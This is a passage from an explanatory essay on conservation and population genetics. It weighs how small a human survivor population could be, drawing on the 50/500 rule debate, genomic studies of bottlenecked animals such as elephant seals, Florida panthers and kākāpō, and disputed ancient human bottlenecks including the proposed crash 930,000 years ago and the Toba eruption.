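Russell Lande raised the long-term figure to about 5,000 in *Mutation and Conservation* (1995). According to Frankham's *Quantitative genetics in conservation biology* (1999), Lande argued that about 90% of the variation from new mutations is harmful and so of no use for adaptation. Counting only the useful tenth of Vm raises the required Ne tenfold.

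Franklin and Frankham objected in 1998 that many estimates of Vm already exclude at least some harmful mutations. They added that genes often explain less than half of a trait's variation. If they explain 30%, the formula gives about 210 instead of 500, or 2,100 instead of 5,000. The long-term number depends on these two quantities, which biologists know only roughly, and on how much variation a population ought to keep.

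Harmful mutations also pose a more direct threat. Selection removes most of them from a large population, but in a small one, chance can spread a mildly harmful mutation until everyone has two copies, leaving selection no better version to favour. Each mutation that spreads this way slightly lowers survival or fertility. If enough accumulate, the population starts to shrink, which strengthens drift and allows mutations that selection used to remove to spread as well. Whitlock and colleagues (2003) call this process mutational meltdown and report that biologists regard it as one of the most serious genetic threats to endangered populations.

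Suppose every newborn carries one new mutation that lowers the number of surviving children by 0.5% in people with one copy and by 1% in people with two. By the standard formula for the spread of a harmful mutation, one such mutation would spread to everyone every three or four generations in a population with an effective size of 50. If women in that population started with 1.47 surviving daughters each, enough for growth of 1.4% a year, growth would stop after about 3,700 years. At an effective size of 500, such a mutation would spread to everyone only once in about 4,400 generations. Mutations a tenth as harmful would still accumulate at that size, but would take about 37,000 years to stop growth.

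In 1995, Michael Lynch, John Conery and Reinhard Bürger developed the theory of how harmful mutations can drive small populations of sexually reproducing species extinct. Rogstad and Pelikan report that they recommended an effective size of at least 100 and a census size of at least 1,000. Lande thought that these mutations could endanger populations with effective sizes of up to a few thousand, and that the risk might be comparable to that from year-to-year changes in the environment.

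These calculations are pessimistic if later mutations can compensate for earlier ones. Lande's own *Genetics and Demography in Biological Conservation* (1988) describes laboratory fruit flies that all had two copies of a seriously harmful mutation. The flies survived, and often regained their normal form as selection acted on other genes.

### The dispute over doubling the rule

Frankham and colleagues argued in 2014 that both numbers in the 50/500 rule should at least double. Using O'Grady and colleagues' estimate of 12 lethal equivalents, they calculated that five generations at an effective size of 50 reduce a wild population's fitness (its combined survival and reproduction) by 26%. They proposed limiting the loss to 10%, which requires an effective size of 142 by their formula. They settled on 100 because the data were limited and purging might help a little. At that size, the same formula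 gives a loss of about 14%, which exceeds their proposed limit.

They also cite direct evidence that 50 is too low. Houseflies kept at an effective size of about 90 for five generations showed inbreeding depression. In a field experiment with the wildflower *Clarkia pulchella*, raising the inbreeding coefficient (F) by 5% increased the share of populations that died out from 25% to 69%. *Severe consequences of habitat fragmentation on genetic diversity* simulated populations of the Macquarie perch, an Australian fish, and found that inbreeding began to harm those with an effective size below 100 within two generations.

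The case for an effective size of 100 is weaker for people. If each person carries three or four lethal equivalents, five generations (about 140 years) at an effective size of 50 would reduce fitness by 7% to 9%, which is within the proposed limit. The older figure of 50 is therefore adequate for that period, unless the survivors are nearly as sensitive to inbreeding as wild animals.

For the long term, Frankham and colleagues rejected bristle number as a guide because it has little effect on survival. They wanted populations to keep their variation in fitness, much of which comes from mildly harmful gene versions that might become useful in a different environment. Drift easily removes these because they are rare. In theory, a population needs an effective size of about 1,000 to hold nearly as much of this variation as a very large one. Fruit flies kept at 500 for 51 to 67 generations had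 lost some of it. Chromosomes with a distinctive visible mutation were 37% more common in newly caught wild flies than in these populations.

Jamieson and Allendorf accept that a population probably needs thousands of members to remain adaptable indefinitely, but they object to using 500 as a threshold for extinction risk. A population in the thousands loses variation slowly, and the usual causes of extinction, such as hunting or new predators, act much faster. On the New Zealand mainland, predators wiped out a genetically varied population of a bird called the saddleback, while a much less varied one survived on an island that rats did not reach until the 1960s.

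In a comparison of 170 threatened species with close relatives that were not threatened, the threatened species had lower heterozygosity in 131 cases. Frankham and others treat this as evidence that genetic problems arise before extinction. Jamieson and Allendorf also dispute this evidence, arguing that low variation is usually a result of decline, not its cause. The comparison cannot show which view is right, because shrinking populations would lose variation whether or not that loss contributed to their decline.

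Franklin joined them in 2014 in a letter defending the original rule. They accused Frankham's group of neglecting purging and of offering neither new data nor convincing theory. In *50/500 rules need upward revision to 100/1000* (2014), Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook answered that they had reviewed the evidence on purging and reached a different conclusion, and that their fruit-fly results were new. A second reply, *50/500 or 100/1000 debate is not about the time frame* (2014), cites simulations, including O'Grady and colleagues', in which inbreeding shortened the median time to extinction by 30% to 40%. These simulations support taking inbreeding seriously, but they do not test whether a population needs 500 or 1,000 to stay adaptable.

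Better evidence on adaptability comes from populations exposed to a new hazard. Frankham's 1999 review describes fruit flies kept for 50 generations at effective sizes from 25 to 500 and then given increasingly salty conditions. The larger the population had been, the more salt it withstood before dying out. In polluted parts of Wales, the species that evolved tolerance of heavy metals were those that already had genetic variation for it (Frankham, 2013). Small populations therefore adapt less well, but this endangers them only if they cannot avoid a change in conditions. People can cope with cold or a new diet through clothing and cooking, so survivors would probably need genetic variation most against disease.

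### How many people make an effective size of 50 or 500

Frankham (1995), in *Effective population size/adult population size ratios in wildlife*, collected 192 estimates of Ne/N from 102 species. The estimates averaged 0.34, but those that allowed for unequal sex ratios, differences in family size and changes in population size over time averaged 0.10 to 0.11. Changes in population size had the largest effect. Frankham and colleagues later suggested 0.1 to 0.2 as a default for wild species.

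Thirteen of the sources in Frankham's list concern people. Those that divide effective population size by the whole population mostly give ratios between 0.2 and 0.5, though one is as low as 0.12. Effective size is smaller partly because only about a third of people in the populations Frankham had in mind are adults of reproductive age. None of the human estimates accounts for changes in population size over time.

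The right ratio therefore depends on what N stands for. A ratio of 0.1 suits a population known only by its average size over many booms and crashes. For a refuge with a steady population, 0.2 to 0.5 is better, so an effective size of 50 would take 100 to 250 people. If the population changes, planners can apply that ratio to each generation's size and take the harmonic mean of the results. Using 0.1 in this calculation would count the crashes twice, because the ratio and the harmonic mean both allow for them.

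### What falling below 500 means

The table shows how slowly genetic drift acts at each disputed population size. It assumes 28-year generations, a ratio of 0.2 to 0.5 and no new mutations.

| Effective size | People needed | Heterozygosity left after 140 years | After 1,120 years | Years to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100–250 | 95% | 67% | 1,900 |
| 100 | 200–500 | 98% | 82% | 3,900 |
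| 500 | 1,000–2,500 | 99.5% | 96% | 19,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000–5,000 | 99.8% | 98% | 39,000 |
| 5,000 | 10,000–25,000 | almost 100% | 99.6% | 190,000 |

For survivors, the choice between 500 and 1,000 hardly matters in the first thousand years. Even Frankham and colleagues write that populations below 1,000 are "not doomed to extinction in the short to medium term". Almost no livestock breed reaches that size, according to *Modelling breeding strategies against genetic defects in a vulnerable cattle breed*, a 2026 study of Swedish Mountain cattle, whose effective size is about 130. But farmers protect their animals from hunger and disease, so the survival of such breeds is only weak evidence about people living without modern medicine.

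Biodiversity policy uses an effective size of 500 as a warning level. The Kunming–Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, an international agreement reached in December 2022, includes an indicator of how many of a species' populations are above that level. Hoban, Forester and colleagues, who helped develop the indicator, say in *Ne Does Not Provide Sufficient Information on Allelic Variation* (2026) that countries will try to measure it by 2026 and 2029. Some national and provincial assessments already report it. Governments can estimate effective size from DNA or, more roughly, from head counts. In many species, they can treat about 5,000 individuals as equivalent to an effective size of 500.

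Hoban and colleagues stress that the indicator measures whether a population can keep its present variation, not how much it has already lost. If humanity regrew from 50 people to a million, it would easily pass the threshold but still lack every gene version that the 50 did not carry. They therefore warn against inferring effective size from a head count after a severe bottleneck. Even a population at the threshold keeps losing rare versions. In a simulation in *Detection of Genetic Patterns in Endangered Marine Species*, populations with an effective size of 500 lost about 18% of their gene versions, while heterozygosity fell only about 1%.

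A group that falls below 500 can stop most further loss by growing. New mutations would slowly rebuild the variation in traits such as height, but at Franklin's rate a population that had lost a tenth of it would need about 100 generations, or 2,800 years. Contact with other survivors can restore variation much faster. Jamieson and Allendorf note that very little migration can maintain substantial variation in a small population, and that the figure of 500 applies to all connected groups combined. A few marriages with another group could bring back lost gene versions within a generation, provided the other group still carried them.

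## What animal populations show after a collapse

Biologists have sequenced the genomes of several animal populations that had fallen to a few dozen members or fewer, including one reduced to a single breeding pair. These cases test the formulas for inbreeding and drift. They also help show how much of the resulting damage natural selection removes, which the formulas do not determine.

### Recoveries from a handful of animals

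By the 1890s hunters had killed so many northern elephant seals that people thought the species was extinct. Between 20 and 100 survived on Guadalupe Island, off Mexico. The population grew to about 350 by 1922 and about 225,000 by 2010. *Genomic and fitness consequences of a near-extinction event* (Hoffman, Vendrami and colleagues, 2024) estimated from modern DNA that the effective population size was about six for six generations.

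Northern elephant seals lost most of their genetic variation. *Genomics of post-bottleneck recovery in the northern elephant seal* (Hoelzel, Gkafas and colleagues, 2024) reports 88% less heterozygosity in modern seals than in five that lived before the collapse. Six generations at an effective population size of six should have removed only 41%. The bottleneck may have been longer or more severe than that, or damage to the old DNA may have inflated the estimate of the original variation.

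The two studies disagree about how much inbreeding harmed the seals. Hoffman and colleagues examined 219 young seals that had died after stranding in California, and found no sign that inbreeding affected their weight, their blubber or what killed them. Because every seal in the sample had stranded, the study could not show whether inbreeding made stranding more likely. Hoelzel and colleagues studied a breeding colony, where females that were more inbred weaned fewer pups per year. Inbreeding accounted for about 14% of the variation among 40 females. One dominant male made 90% of the observed matings in his harem but fathered only 24% of the pups tested. He had no working copy of four of the five male-fertility genes the researchers examined. Despite such problems, the population grew by about 7.6% a year.

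The black robin of the Chatham Islands, 800 km east of New Zealand, came even closer to extinction. About 35 birds lived on one small island from 1893 until they fell to seven in the 1970s. Conservationists moved the survivors to a neighbouring island in 1976, where they dwindled to five, and every robin alive today descends from one pair. By 2021 there were 298. *Genomic trajectories of a near-extinction event in the Chatham Island black robin* (von Seth, van der Valk and colleagues, 2022) reports that modern robins have about half the heterozygosity of museum specimens. Descent from a single pair would remove only a quarter, so the decades on one small island and later inbreeding probably account for the rest. The robins survive and breed well, but a harmful inherited habit of laying eggs on the rim of the nest persists at a rate of about 20%.

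### How purging works

Purging might explain why these animals did so well. For example, a recessive gene version might kill all offspring with two copies and make up 1 in 1,000 copies of that gene. Without inbreeding, it kills one in a million offspring, and those deaths remove 0.1% of the harmful copies each generation. If the average inbreeding coefficient (F) rises to 0.1, it kills about one in 10,000 offspring, and the deaths remove about 10% of the harmful copies each generation.

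Those deaths are how purging works, so a population cannot have the benefit without the cost. At the Hutterite estimate of 0.58 lethal genes per founder, 100 founders would carry 58 harmful copies. Each death removes two, so a group that stayed the same size would lose about 29 children before selection had cleared them all. (Chance eliminates some of these genes without any deaths but makes others more common, and on average the two effects cancel out.)

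Selection purges harmful gene variants more effectively when inbreeding is slow. At an effective population size of 5, the inbreeding coefficient (F) reaches 0.65 in ten generations, which gives selection little time to act before chance has spread many harmful variants to the whole population. At an effective size of 50, F takes about 105 generations to reach the same level.

Mildly harmful mutations, the kind that cause mutational meltdown, mostly escape purging and can still spread through the whole population. Chance outweighs selection when a mutation reduces the number of surviving offspring by less than roughly 1/(2Ne), where Ne is the effective population size. For an effective size of 50, that threshold is 1%.

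Hoffman and colleagues counted an average of 236 probably harmful gene copies in each northern elephant seal, compared with 366 in each southern elephant seal, a related species that did not go through the northern seals' population collapse. But the northern seals carried more of them in double dose, 202 against 164. Some of these differences may date from the separation of the two species, but in simulations of the collapse alone, the harm from expressed mutations still roughly doubled.

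Breeders sometimes consider mating relatives on purpose to speed up purging. *Inbreeding Depression in Wild Mammals* cites simulations of conservation programmes in which this never raised fitness and usually reduced genetic variation. It also warns that fitness tends to fall before any purging takes effect.

### Populations that stayed small for thousands of years

The last woolly mammoths lived on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, from about 10,000 to 4,000 years ago. The population began with fewer than ten animals and then held at about 300 breeding individuals, according to Stockholm University's *New genetic study reveals the woolly mammoths' journey towards extinction* (2024). It lasted 6,000 years, or more than 200 generations, so mammoth generations were about as long as human ones. In *Temporal dynamics of woolly mammoth genome erosion prior to extinction* (2024), Dehasque, Morales and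 colleagues compared 21 Siberian mammoth genomes and found that highly harmful mutations had disappeared while mildly harmful ones slowly built up. They infer that inbreeding depression lasted for hundreds of generations.

The mammoths' numbers nevertheless stayed steady until a few generations before the end, then fell very fast. That does not look like mutational meltdown, which should shrink a population gradually. Vincent Lynch, an evolutionary biologist quoted in Science News' *The last woolly mammoths offer new clues*, considers the study good evidence against a meltdown but not enough to exclude one. The researchers could not analyse the mammoths' final 300 years. Accumulated mutations might also have left the mammoths less able to survive a new disease or a change in climate.

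Foxes on California's Channel Islands have lasted even longer. *Gazella arabica dareshurii*, a study of a similarly isolated gazelle, cites genomic work showing that the foxes have far fewer strongly harmful mutations than mainland foxes after more than 9,000 years apart. They also lack the birth defects common in other inbred populations. Researchers disagree about whether the foxes are free of inbreeding depression, because they have few young, suffer from different diseases on different islands and carry many probably harmful gene versions. *Genomic Assessment of Cancer Susceptibility in the Threatened Catalina Island Fox* examines whether such versions contribute to cancer on one of the islands.

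The vaquita, a Mexican porpoise with about ten animals left, was rare long before fishing nets began to kill it. *The critically endangered vaquita is not doomed to extinction by inbreeding depression* (2022) found few harmful variants in 20 genomes. But a species with few harmful variants can still die out if the original cause of its decline continues. In the study's simulations, the vaquita had a 6% chance of extinction if deaths in nets stopped completely, but 62% if they fell by only 80%.

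The kākāpō, a flightless New Zealand parrot, is stronger evidence that purging is incomplete. Nearly all its ancestry comes from an island population that had been isolated for about 10,000 years and had already lost many harmful mutations. There were 237 birds in December 2025, and about 61% of eggs fail to hatch. *Genomic Architecture of Inbreeding Depression Associated With Hatching Failure* (Foster, Grosser and colleagues, 2026) reports that females that were more inbred laid as many eggs as other females but hatched fewer. No single chromosome had an especially large effect, so the damage probably comes from many mutations with small effects, which purging removes poorly.

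Other species fit the same pattern. Severe bottlenecks in Alpine ibex seem to have removed highly harmful mutations while milder ones accumulated. A small, isolated population of Indian tigers carries the fewest gene-disabling mutations of the populations studied but has the highest predicted inbreeding depression. Inbreeding lowers survival among the Southern Resident killer whales of the North Pacific, despite genetic signs of purging.

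A population can also lose harmful mutations by chance. The fur trade nearly wiped out koalas in the Australian state of Victoria in the late 1800s. A study of 418 koala genomes, which Scientific American reported in March 2026, found that the effective size of the Victorian populations is now recovering. They carry fewer harmful mutations than other koalas, which the researchers attribute mainly to chance losses during the bottleneck. As the koalas multiplied, new rare gene versions began to appear. The recovery is far from complete, as many of these animals are still inbred and deformed.

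### When inbreeding does visible damage, and outsiders help

The wolves of Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior, spent about 70 years at 10 to 50 animals with almost no contact with the mainland. *Strongly deleterious mutations are a primary determinant of extinction risk* describes what happened after one mainland male arrived in 1997. He had 34 offspring, and the population at first seemed to benefit. His descendants then mated with one another, and some of their young inherited two copies of harmful recessive genes that he had probably carried in single copies. Researchers found malformations of the lower spine in 58% of the wolves they examined. By 2016 only two closely related adults remained, and the authorities approved a plan to bring in 20 to 30 wolves.

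High inbreeding does not always end this way. Wolves on Prince of Wales Island in Alaska are more inbred than those on Isle Royale, yet their numbers are stable or growing (Zarn, Roffler and colleagues, 2025, *Genomic Analysis Reveals Inbreeding in an Island Population of Alexander Archipelago Wolves*).

The best-documented rescue is the Florida panther's. By the early 1990s only 20 to 30 panthers remained, more than 1,000 km from other pumas, and their effective population size was 2.7. About 85% had kinked tails, and 55% of males had undescended testicles. Population models projected extinction within 25 to 40 years. In 1995 wildlife managers released eight female pumas from Texas, five of which bred.

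*Multi-generational benefits of genetic rescue* (Onorato, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) followed the results for five generations. The population grew more than fivefold, and its effective size rose to 62. The rate of kinked tails fell to 22% and that of undescended testicles to 7%. Some of the growth could have come from adding eight animals or from better protection, but kittens with more Texas ancestry survived better than others born into the same population, which points to a genetic benefit.

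*Genetic rescue of Florida panthers reduced homozygosity* (Aguilar-Gómez, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of the genome in long stretches where both copies match fell from 63% to 28% after the rescue, while the number of harmful variants did not fall. The newcomers' normal gene copies masked the panthers' harmful ones. In simulations where the effective population size stayed at 50, fitness dropped again within 20 generations, and little of the benefit was left after 100. For people, 20 generations would be about 560 years, which is ample time for a population to grow out of danger if it has land to expand into.

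Rescue usually works at first. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Frankham found that gene flow from outside benefited small, inbred populations in 92.9% of 156 cases. But Onorato and colleagues note that more than 80% of the data sets concerned plants or short-lived invertebrates. Only 30 cases went beyond the second generation of mixed offspring, and only one of those involved a vertebrate, a small desert fish. At Isle Royale the benefit faded after two or three generations, so most of these studies would have ended too early to detect a similar failure.

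Biologists disagree about the lesson of Isle Royale. Kyriazis and colleagues recommend taking migrants from small or medium-sized populations, which tend to carry fewer hidden lethal genes than large ones. Ralls and colleagues reply that the unplanned arrival of one male was not a proper rescue, and that managers should seek as much genetic diversity as possible. Human survivors could not choose between small and large source populations, because every group would descend from today's very large one. They would be safest admitting several unrelated newcomers and not letting any one of them parent a large share of the next generation.

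Mixing two populations can do harm if they are separate species, differ in their chromosomes, live in different environments or have exchanged no genes for at least 500 years. Groups of human survivors would belong to the same species and have the same basic set of chromosomes, and most would come from societies that were mixing until the catastrophe, so the danger would be slight.

### The collapses that nobody could study

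Biologists can only sample living animals or remains that happen to last, which makes recovery look easier than it is. Hoffman and colleagues' simulations give some idea of how much easier. They ran the elephant seals' collapse 100 times for each of several limits on population size during the hunting years:

| Limit during the collapse | Share of simulated populations that died out |
|---|---|
| 50 | 100% |
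| 100 | 98% |
| 250 | 41% |
| 500 or 1,000 | 0% |

Without harmful mutations, none of the simulated populations died out. The limits of 100 and 250 gave the closest match to the real seals' history, and Hoffman and colleagues call the species' survival "a fortunate outcome". At the limit of 100, the odds of survival were 1 in 50, and the two surviving populations fell to 7 and 12 animals before recovering. Anyone who studied only those two would wrongly conclude that a dozen seals are enough.

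The same bias affects the evidence for purging. Populations that started with fewer lethal genes were more likely to survive, so a low count in their descendants partly reflects which populations survived to be sampled.

Some species may go extinct without any genetic warning. *Genome Shows no Recent Inbreeding in Near-Extinction Woolly Rhinoceros Sample* (2026) describes woolly rhinoceros tissue found in an ancient wolf's stomach. The rhinoceros lived near the end of its species' existence, but its genome has no mark of recent inbreeding, which suggests that the population fell too quickly for inbreeding to leave one.

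A complete list of vanished populations would make recovery look less likely than it is, because hunters, introduced predators or habitat loss kept reducing many of them until they died out. Some would presumably have recovered if the pressure had stopped.

### What carries over to people

Slow breeding is less of a genetic handicap for humans than it seems, because drift and inbreeding build up by the generation. Elephant seals have a generation of about six years, so their growth of 7.6% a year came to about 55% per generation. People growing at 2% a year would increase by about 74% per generation. A human group starting from the same effective size would therefore lose less variation as it grew.

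Slow breeding matters more for disasters, because the number a population faces depends on how many years it takes to recover. The seals went from 350 to 225,000 in 88 years. People increasing at 2% a year would need about 325 years for the same growth, and would face nearly four times as many bad winters and epidemics in that time.

People also have a less skewed mating system than many of these animals. A few bulls father most elephant seal pups, and *Genomic signatures of inbreeding in a critically endangered parrot, the kākāpō* reports that one male kākāpō had fathered 22 chicks in a population of about 200 adults. Survivors could increase their effective population size without adding people by keeping family records and spreading births across many parents. They could also nurse sick children, which would slow purging but save lives, and the lives saved would matter more than the small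 benefit that can be expected from purging.

Human survivors would carry more harmful recessive genes than island foxes and vaquitas, which had thousands of years at low numbers to lose the worst of theirs. The survivors would come straight from a population of billions, so elephant seals and Florida panthers are closer models in that respect.

People also helped the robin, the kākāpō and the panther by moving the birds to safer islands, incubating kākāpō eggs and bringing in pumas from Texas. Survivors of a global catastrophe would have to do the equivalent work themselves while growing their own food.

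## Did human ancestors ever come close to extinction?

A population crash that human ancestors survived would be a better guide to human recovery than any crash in seals or parrots. Geneticists have claimed several, the most severe about 930,000 years ago. Fossils from that time are scarce and too old to yield DNA, so the evidence comes mainly from the genomes of people alive today.

### How genomes record past population size

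A person's two copies of any stretch of DNA descend from one ancestral copy. Both lines of descent have since gathered mutations at a roughly steady rate, so the number of differences between the two copies indicates how long ago the ancestral copy existed. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* (Cousins, Scally and Durbin, 2025) uses a typical difference of 8 per 10,000 DNA letters and a mutation rate of 1.25 per 100 million letters per generation. With these figures, the ancestral copy existed on average 0.0008/(2 × 1.25 × 10^−8) = 32,000 generations ago, or about 900,000 years ago.

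The age of the common ancestor varies along the genome, because chromosomes exchange segments in every generation and each segment has its own ancestry. Two lines of descent merge in any given generation with probability 1/(2Ne), where Ne is the effective population size at the time. If an unusually large share of segments have common ancestors from the same period, the population was probably small then. *Not Just Ne Ne-more* (Peede, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) explains how a popular method called PSMC applies this to a single person's genome. PSMC estimates the ages from the spacing of the differences, calculates how fast lines merged in each period, and takes the inverse of that rate as the effective size.

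Other methods use the site frequency spectrum, a count of how many mutations appear once in a sample of genomes, how many appear twice, and so on. In a population of constant size, the number of mutations found in i copies is proportional to 1/i, so twice as many mutations appear once as appear twice. Population growth adds rare mutations, while an ancient crash mainly alters the numbers of common ones, which tend to be old. Researchers look for the population history whose predicted spectrum best matches the observed one.

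Both approaches can miss a short crash. The share of the remaining pairs of lines that merge during a crash follows the same formula as the inbreeding coefficient. Ten generations at an effective size of 500 would merge only 1% of them, although observers at the time would have considered the species endangered. A hundred generations at 5,000 would also merge 1%, so a short, severe crash and a long, mild one can look the same by this measure. The Molecular Ecologist's *Opening Pandora's box* (2016) warns that PSMC does not recover sudden changes in population size, or any changes in human population size in the past 10,000 years.

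Separation between groups causes a different error. Lines in two isolated groups cannot merge until they reach back to a time when the groups were in contact, and this delay makes the population look larger than it was. Cousins and colleagues also point to a mathematical result showing that, for any history of changing size in a single, freely mixing population, some history of divided groups of constant size gives exactly the same merging rates for pairs of lines. An apparent crash may therefore be a change in how much groups mixed.

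### The claimed crash 930,000 years ago

Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, used a new program, FitCoal, to fit the frequency spectrum of 3,154 genomes. They inferred that human ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed there for about 117,000 years. Taub (2024), in *Did Humans Almost Go Extinct 900,000 Years Ago?*, puts the fall at 98.7%.

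The figure of 1,280 is an effective population size. Frankham's surveys suggest that effective size is 0.1 to 0.5 of actual size, so it would correspond to roughly 2,600 to 13,000 living people. The crash is more remarkable for its length than its depth. If a generation is 24 years, as Hu and colleagues assumed, the crash lasted almost 4,900 generations and would have removed 85% of the population's earlier heterozygosity.

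*Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* (2010) presented an earlier, milder version of the idea. It reports that 19% of the genes studied had a common ancestor more than 2 million years old, whereas a constant effective population size of 10,000 predicts about 2%. The best fit was a lasting drop from 100,000 to 10,000 about 980,000 years ago. This is close to Hu and colleagues' date, but a population of 10,000 is not near extinction, and long separation between groups could also have kept such old lineages apart.

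Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, tested whether the spectrum can support such a specific conclusion. They calculated the spectrum expected from Hu and colleagues' history, then used a program called mushi to find a history without sudden large changes that would produce nearly the same spectrum. This smooth history contained only a mild decline, but when they gave FitCoal the exact spectrum expected from it, FitCoal returned a sharp, severe crash. Two methods that use more of the information in the genome, Relate and MSMC2, roughly recovered the true history from simulated DNA.

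Deng and colleagues chose the smooth history because it resembles the crash, so their test cannot show that no crash occurred. It does show that FitCoal would infer a crash whether or not one happened. They did not run the opposite test, which would check whether Relate and MSMC2 detect a crash that did happen.

Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, reanalysed the real data and found that a
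history with the crash fits worse than one of a single mixed population without it. A review by Gutenkunst (2026), *Two blind spots in the demographic inference of human origins*, reports that FitCoal performed well overall in one set of simulations but sometimes produced false ancient crashes. The review also describes a separate analysis that combined the frequency spectrum with the ages of shared ancestors and the way neighbouring mutations are inherited together, and found little support for a dramatic crash.

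Aylwyn Scally, a geneticist at Cambridge, told Taub that present-day genetic differences are "very uninformative about anything beyond about 200,000 years ...". That limit seems too strict, since the average pair of gene copies shares an ancestor about 900,000 years old, and Scally's own paper with Cousins and Durbin reconstructs events from 1.5 million years ago. But he is right that a large sample helps less than it seems to. The 3,154 people carry 6,308 copies of each gene. In a population with a constant effective size of 16,000, which is consistent with the 900,000-year average, those copies would descend from only two or three that existed 930,000 years ago, so sequencing another thousand people would add almost nothing about that period.

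### Does a more accurate calculation settle the dispute?

Li Haipeng's team, which developed FitCoal, replied in July 2026 with *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compared FitCoal and mushi with the average of ten billion simulations. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), FitCoal matched the simulated spectrum in 194 of 215 categories and was very close in the rest, while mushi's errors were about a hundred times as large. When the team also simulated genomes from a population that had crashed, FitCoal detected the crash but mushi did not.

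This accuracy applies to calculating a spectrum from a known history, but the objection is about inferring an unknown history from a spectrum. If two histories predict nearly the same spectrum, calculating both spectra more precisely does not help distinguish them unless data from real genomes are precise enough to detect the difference. Sequencing errors, natural selection and past separation between groups also affect real spectra, and a better calculation does not remove these effects.

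Accuracy could still matter because Deng and colleagues used mushi to build their smooth history. If mushi miscalculated, the two predicted spectra may be less alike than they thought. For this to help their case, Li's team would need to show that the smooth history fits the real data clearly worse than the crash does when FitCoal calculates both spectra. Finding a crash in simulated data that contain one would not show this, because a method can detect every real crash and still report crashes that never happened. Mushi's failure to find the simulated crash is also unsurprising if Zhou and colleagues kept Deng's settings, which ruled out sharp changes.

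The reply does weaken another objection. Hu and colleagues had found the crash only in African genomes. Deng and colleagues called this counter-intuitive, because non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago and so had the same ancestors at the time of the crash. Li's team now reports no significant difference between African and non-African genomes. The original difference was probably never strong evidence against the crash, since non-Africans' ancestors later went through their own population reduction, and Gutenkunst notes that the frequency spectrum shows almost nothing of events before such a reduction. But a fault in the method, or an ancient division within the population ancestral to all humans, would also produce a signal in everyone.

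Li's team also cites a gap in the African fossil record, a colder and more variable climate, the fusion of two ancestral chromosomes into human chromosome 2, and a later increase in brain size, but none of these measures population size. *Did our ancestors nearly die out?*, a commentary published alongside the 2023 paper, describes the fossil and archaeological records of the period as relatively sparse, so a gap in them is weak evidence. In the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer is surprised that severe global climate change left no wider gap, given the fossils known from other parts of the world.

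Some reduction may still have happened. In Cousins and colleagues' model, the ancestors of modern humans split into two populations about 1.5 million years ago and rejoined about 300,000 years ago. One contributed about 80% of later ancestry and the other 20%. This history fits the genomes much better than a single mixed population does. The larger contributor went through a severe bottleneck just after the split, and the researchers found no equally good fit without it. But the other population had an estimated effective size of about 39,000, so the species as a whole was not close to dying out. The model allows only one split and one reunion. Gutenkunst notes that the program behind it cannot represent populations that kept exchanging members, so Cousins and colleagues could not test that alternative. He also cites a 2026 paper by Mackintosh that fitted both kinds of history and a single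 mixed population to the same data, and rejected the single mixed population.

The 117,000-year crash is therefore possible but poorly supported. Its defenders have given better evidence that their program is precise, but they have not shown that the data cannot be explained without a crash.

### The spread out of Africa

Geneticists agree much more widely about the population reduction that accompanied the spread of modern humans out of Africa, roughly 50,000 to 70,000 years ago. People of European or Asian descent have about a quarter less heterozygosity than people in much of Africa, and genetic variation generally declines with distance from the continent. The event is recent enough that many separate lines of descent survive from before it, and geneticists can compare the affected populations with African populations that did not go through the same reduction.

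Even here, DNA does not give a head count, because losing a quarter of genetic diversity fits either an effective size of 1,000 for about 16,000 years or one of 100 for about 1,600 years. Other features of the genome suggest that a long reduction to around a thousand or a few thousand is more likely than a very brief crash, although several small groups leaving Africa one after another would produce a similar pattern. The reduction affected one branch of humanity, while larger populations continued in Africa.

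Researchers have also proposed a population crash in Africa during the cold period from about 190,000 to 130,000 years ago. According to *The First Modern Human Dispersals across Africa* (2013), genetic studies suggest that any bottleneck at that time was probably very shallow.

### The Toba eruption

About 74,000 years ago, the Toba volcano on Sumatra produced one of the largest eruptions of the past few million years. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose argued that it caused a volcanic winter that left only several thousand people alive. Popular accounts still repeat the idea. For example, Ancient Origins' *How Humans Survived the Toba Supervolcano Eruption 74,000 Years Ago* calls the eruption a near-extinction event.

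Evidence from several regions counts against the idea that the Toba eruption nearly wiped out humans. At Pinnacle Point on the South African coast, excavators found microscopic glass from Toba in layers that people occupied before, during and after the ash fell, with no sign that they left. At Shinfa-Metema in Ethiopia, people stayed and ate more fish as the climate became drier. In southern India, much nearer the volcano, similar stone tools lie below and above a thick bed of ash, though archaeologists dispute whether modern humans made them. Sediment from Lake Malawi has no trace of severe cooling in East Africa.

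A handful of sites cannot show how many people died elsewhere, and genomes cannot either, because a short decline has little effect on genetic diversity. A fall to an effective population size of 5,000 for ten generations, for example, would have removed only 0.1% of heterozygosity. A brief drop in numbers is therefore still possible, but communities on different continents seem to have survived the eruption, which is hard to reconcile with a worldwide collapse.

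### Neanderthals and other isolated people

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years, often in very small groups. One woman from the Altai Mountains of Siberia had parents as closely related as half-siblings, and long stretches of matching DNA in Siberian Neanderthals suggest local populations of fewer than 60. Gutenkunst reports that eastern and western Neanderthals differed genetically more than any two human populations do today. Accounting for genes Neanderthals received from modern humans lowers estimates of the Neanderthals' effective population size by about 20%.

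Groups of that size could not have stayed closed for long. At an effective size of 60, the inbreeding coefficient would reach 0.57 in 100 generations, or about 2,800 years. Occasional marriages between groups must have kept it lower, or newcomers must have replaced groups that died out. The genome of a girl with a Neanderthal mother and a father from the Denisovans, another ancient human population, is direct evidence that distant groups met. However, Gutenkunst had only five detailed Neanderthal genomes, and Siberia was at the edge of the Neanderthals' range, where groups may have been unusually small.

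Modern humans have also survived long periods of isolation. *Northwest African Neolithic initiated by migrants from Iberia and Levant* (2023) describes a population in what is now Morocco that had very low genetic diversity after a severe bottleneck. It survived for at least 7,000 years, or about 250 generations, without substantial gene flow from across the Mediterranean. As with the Wrangel Island mammoths, low diversity did not lead to rapid extinction.

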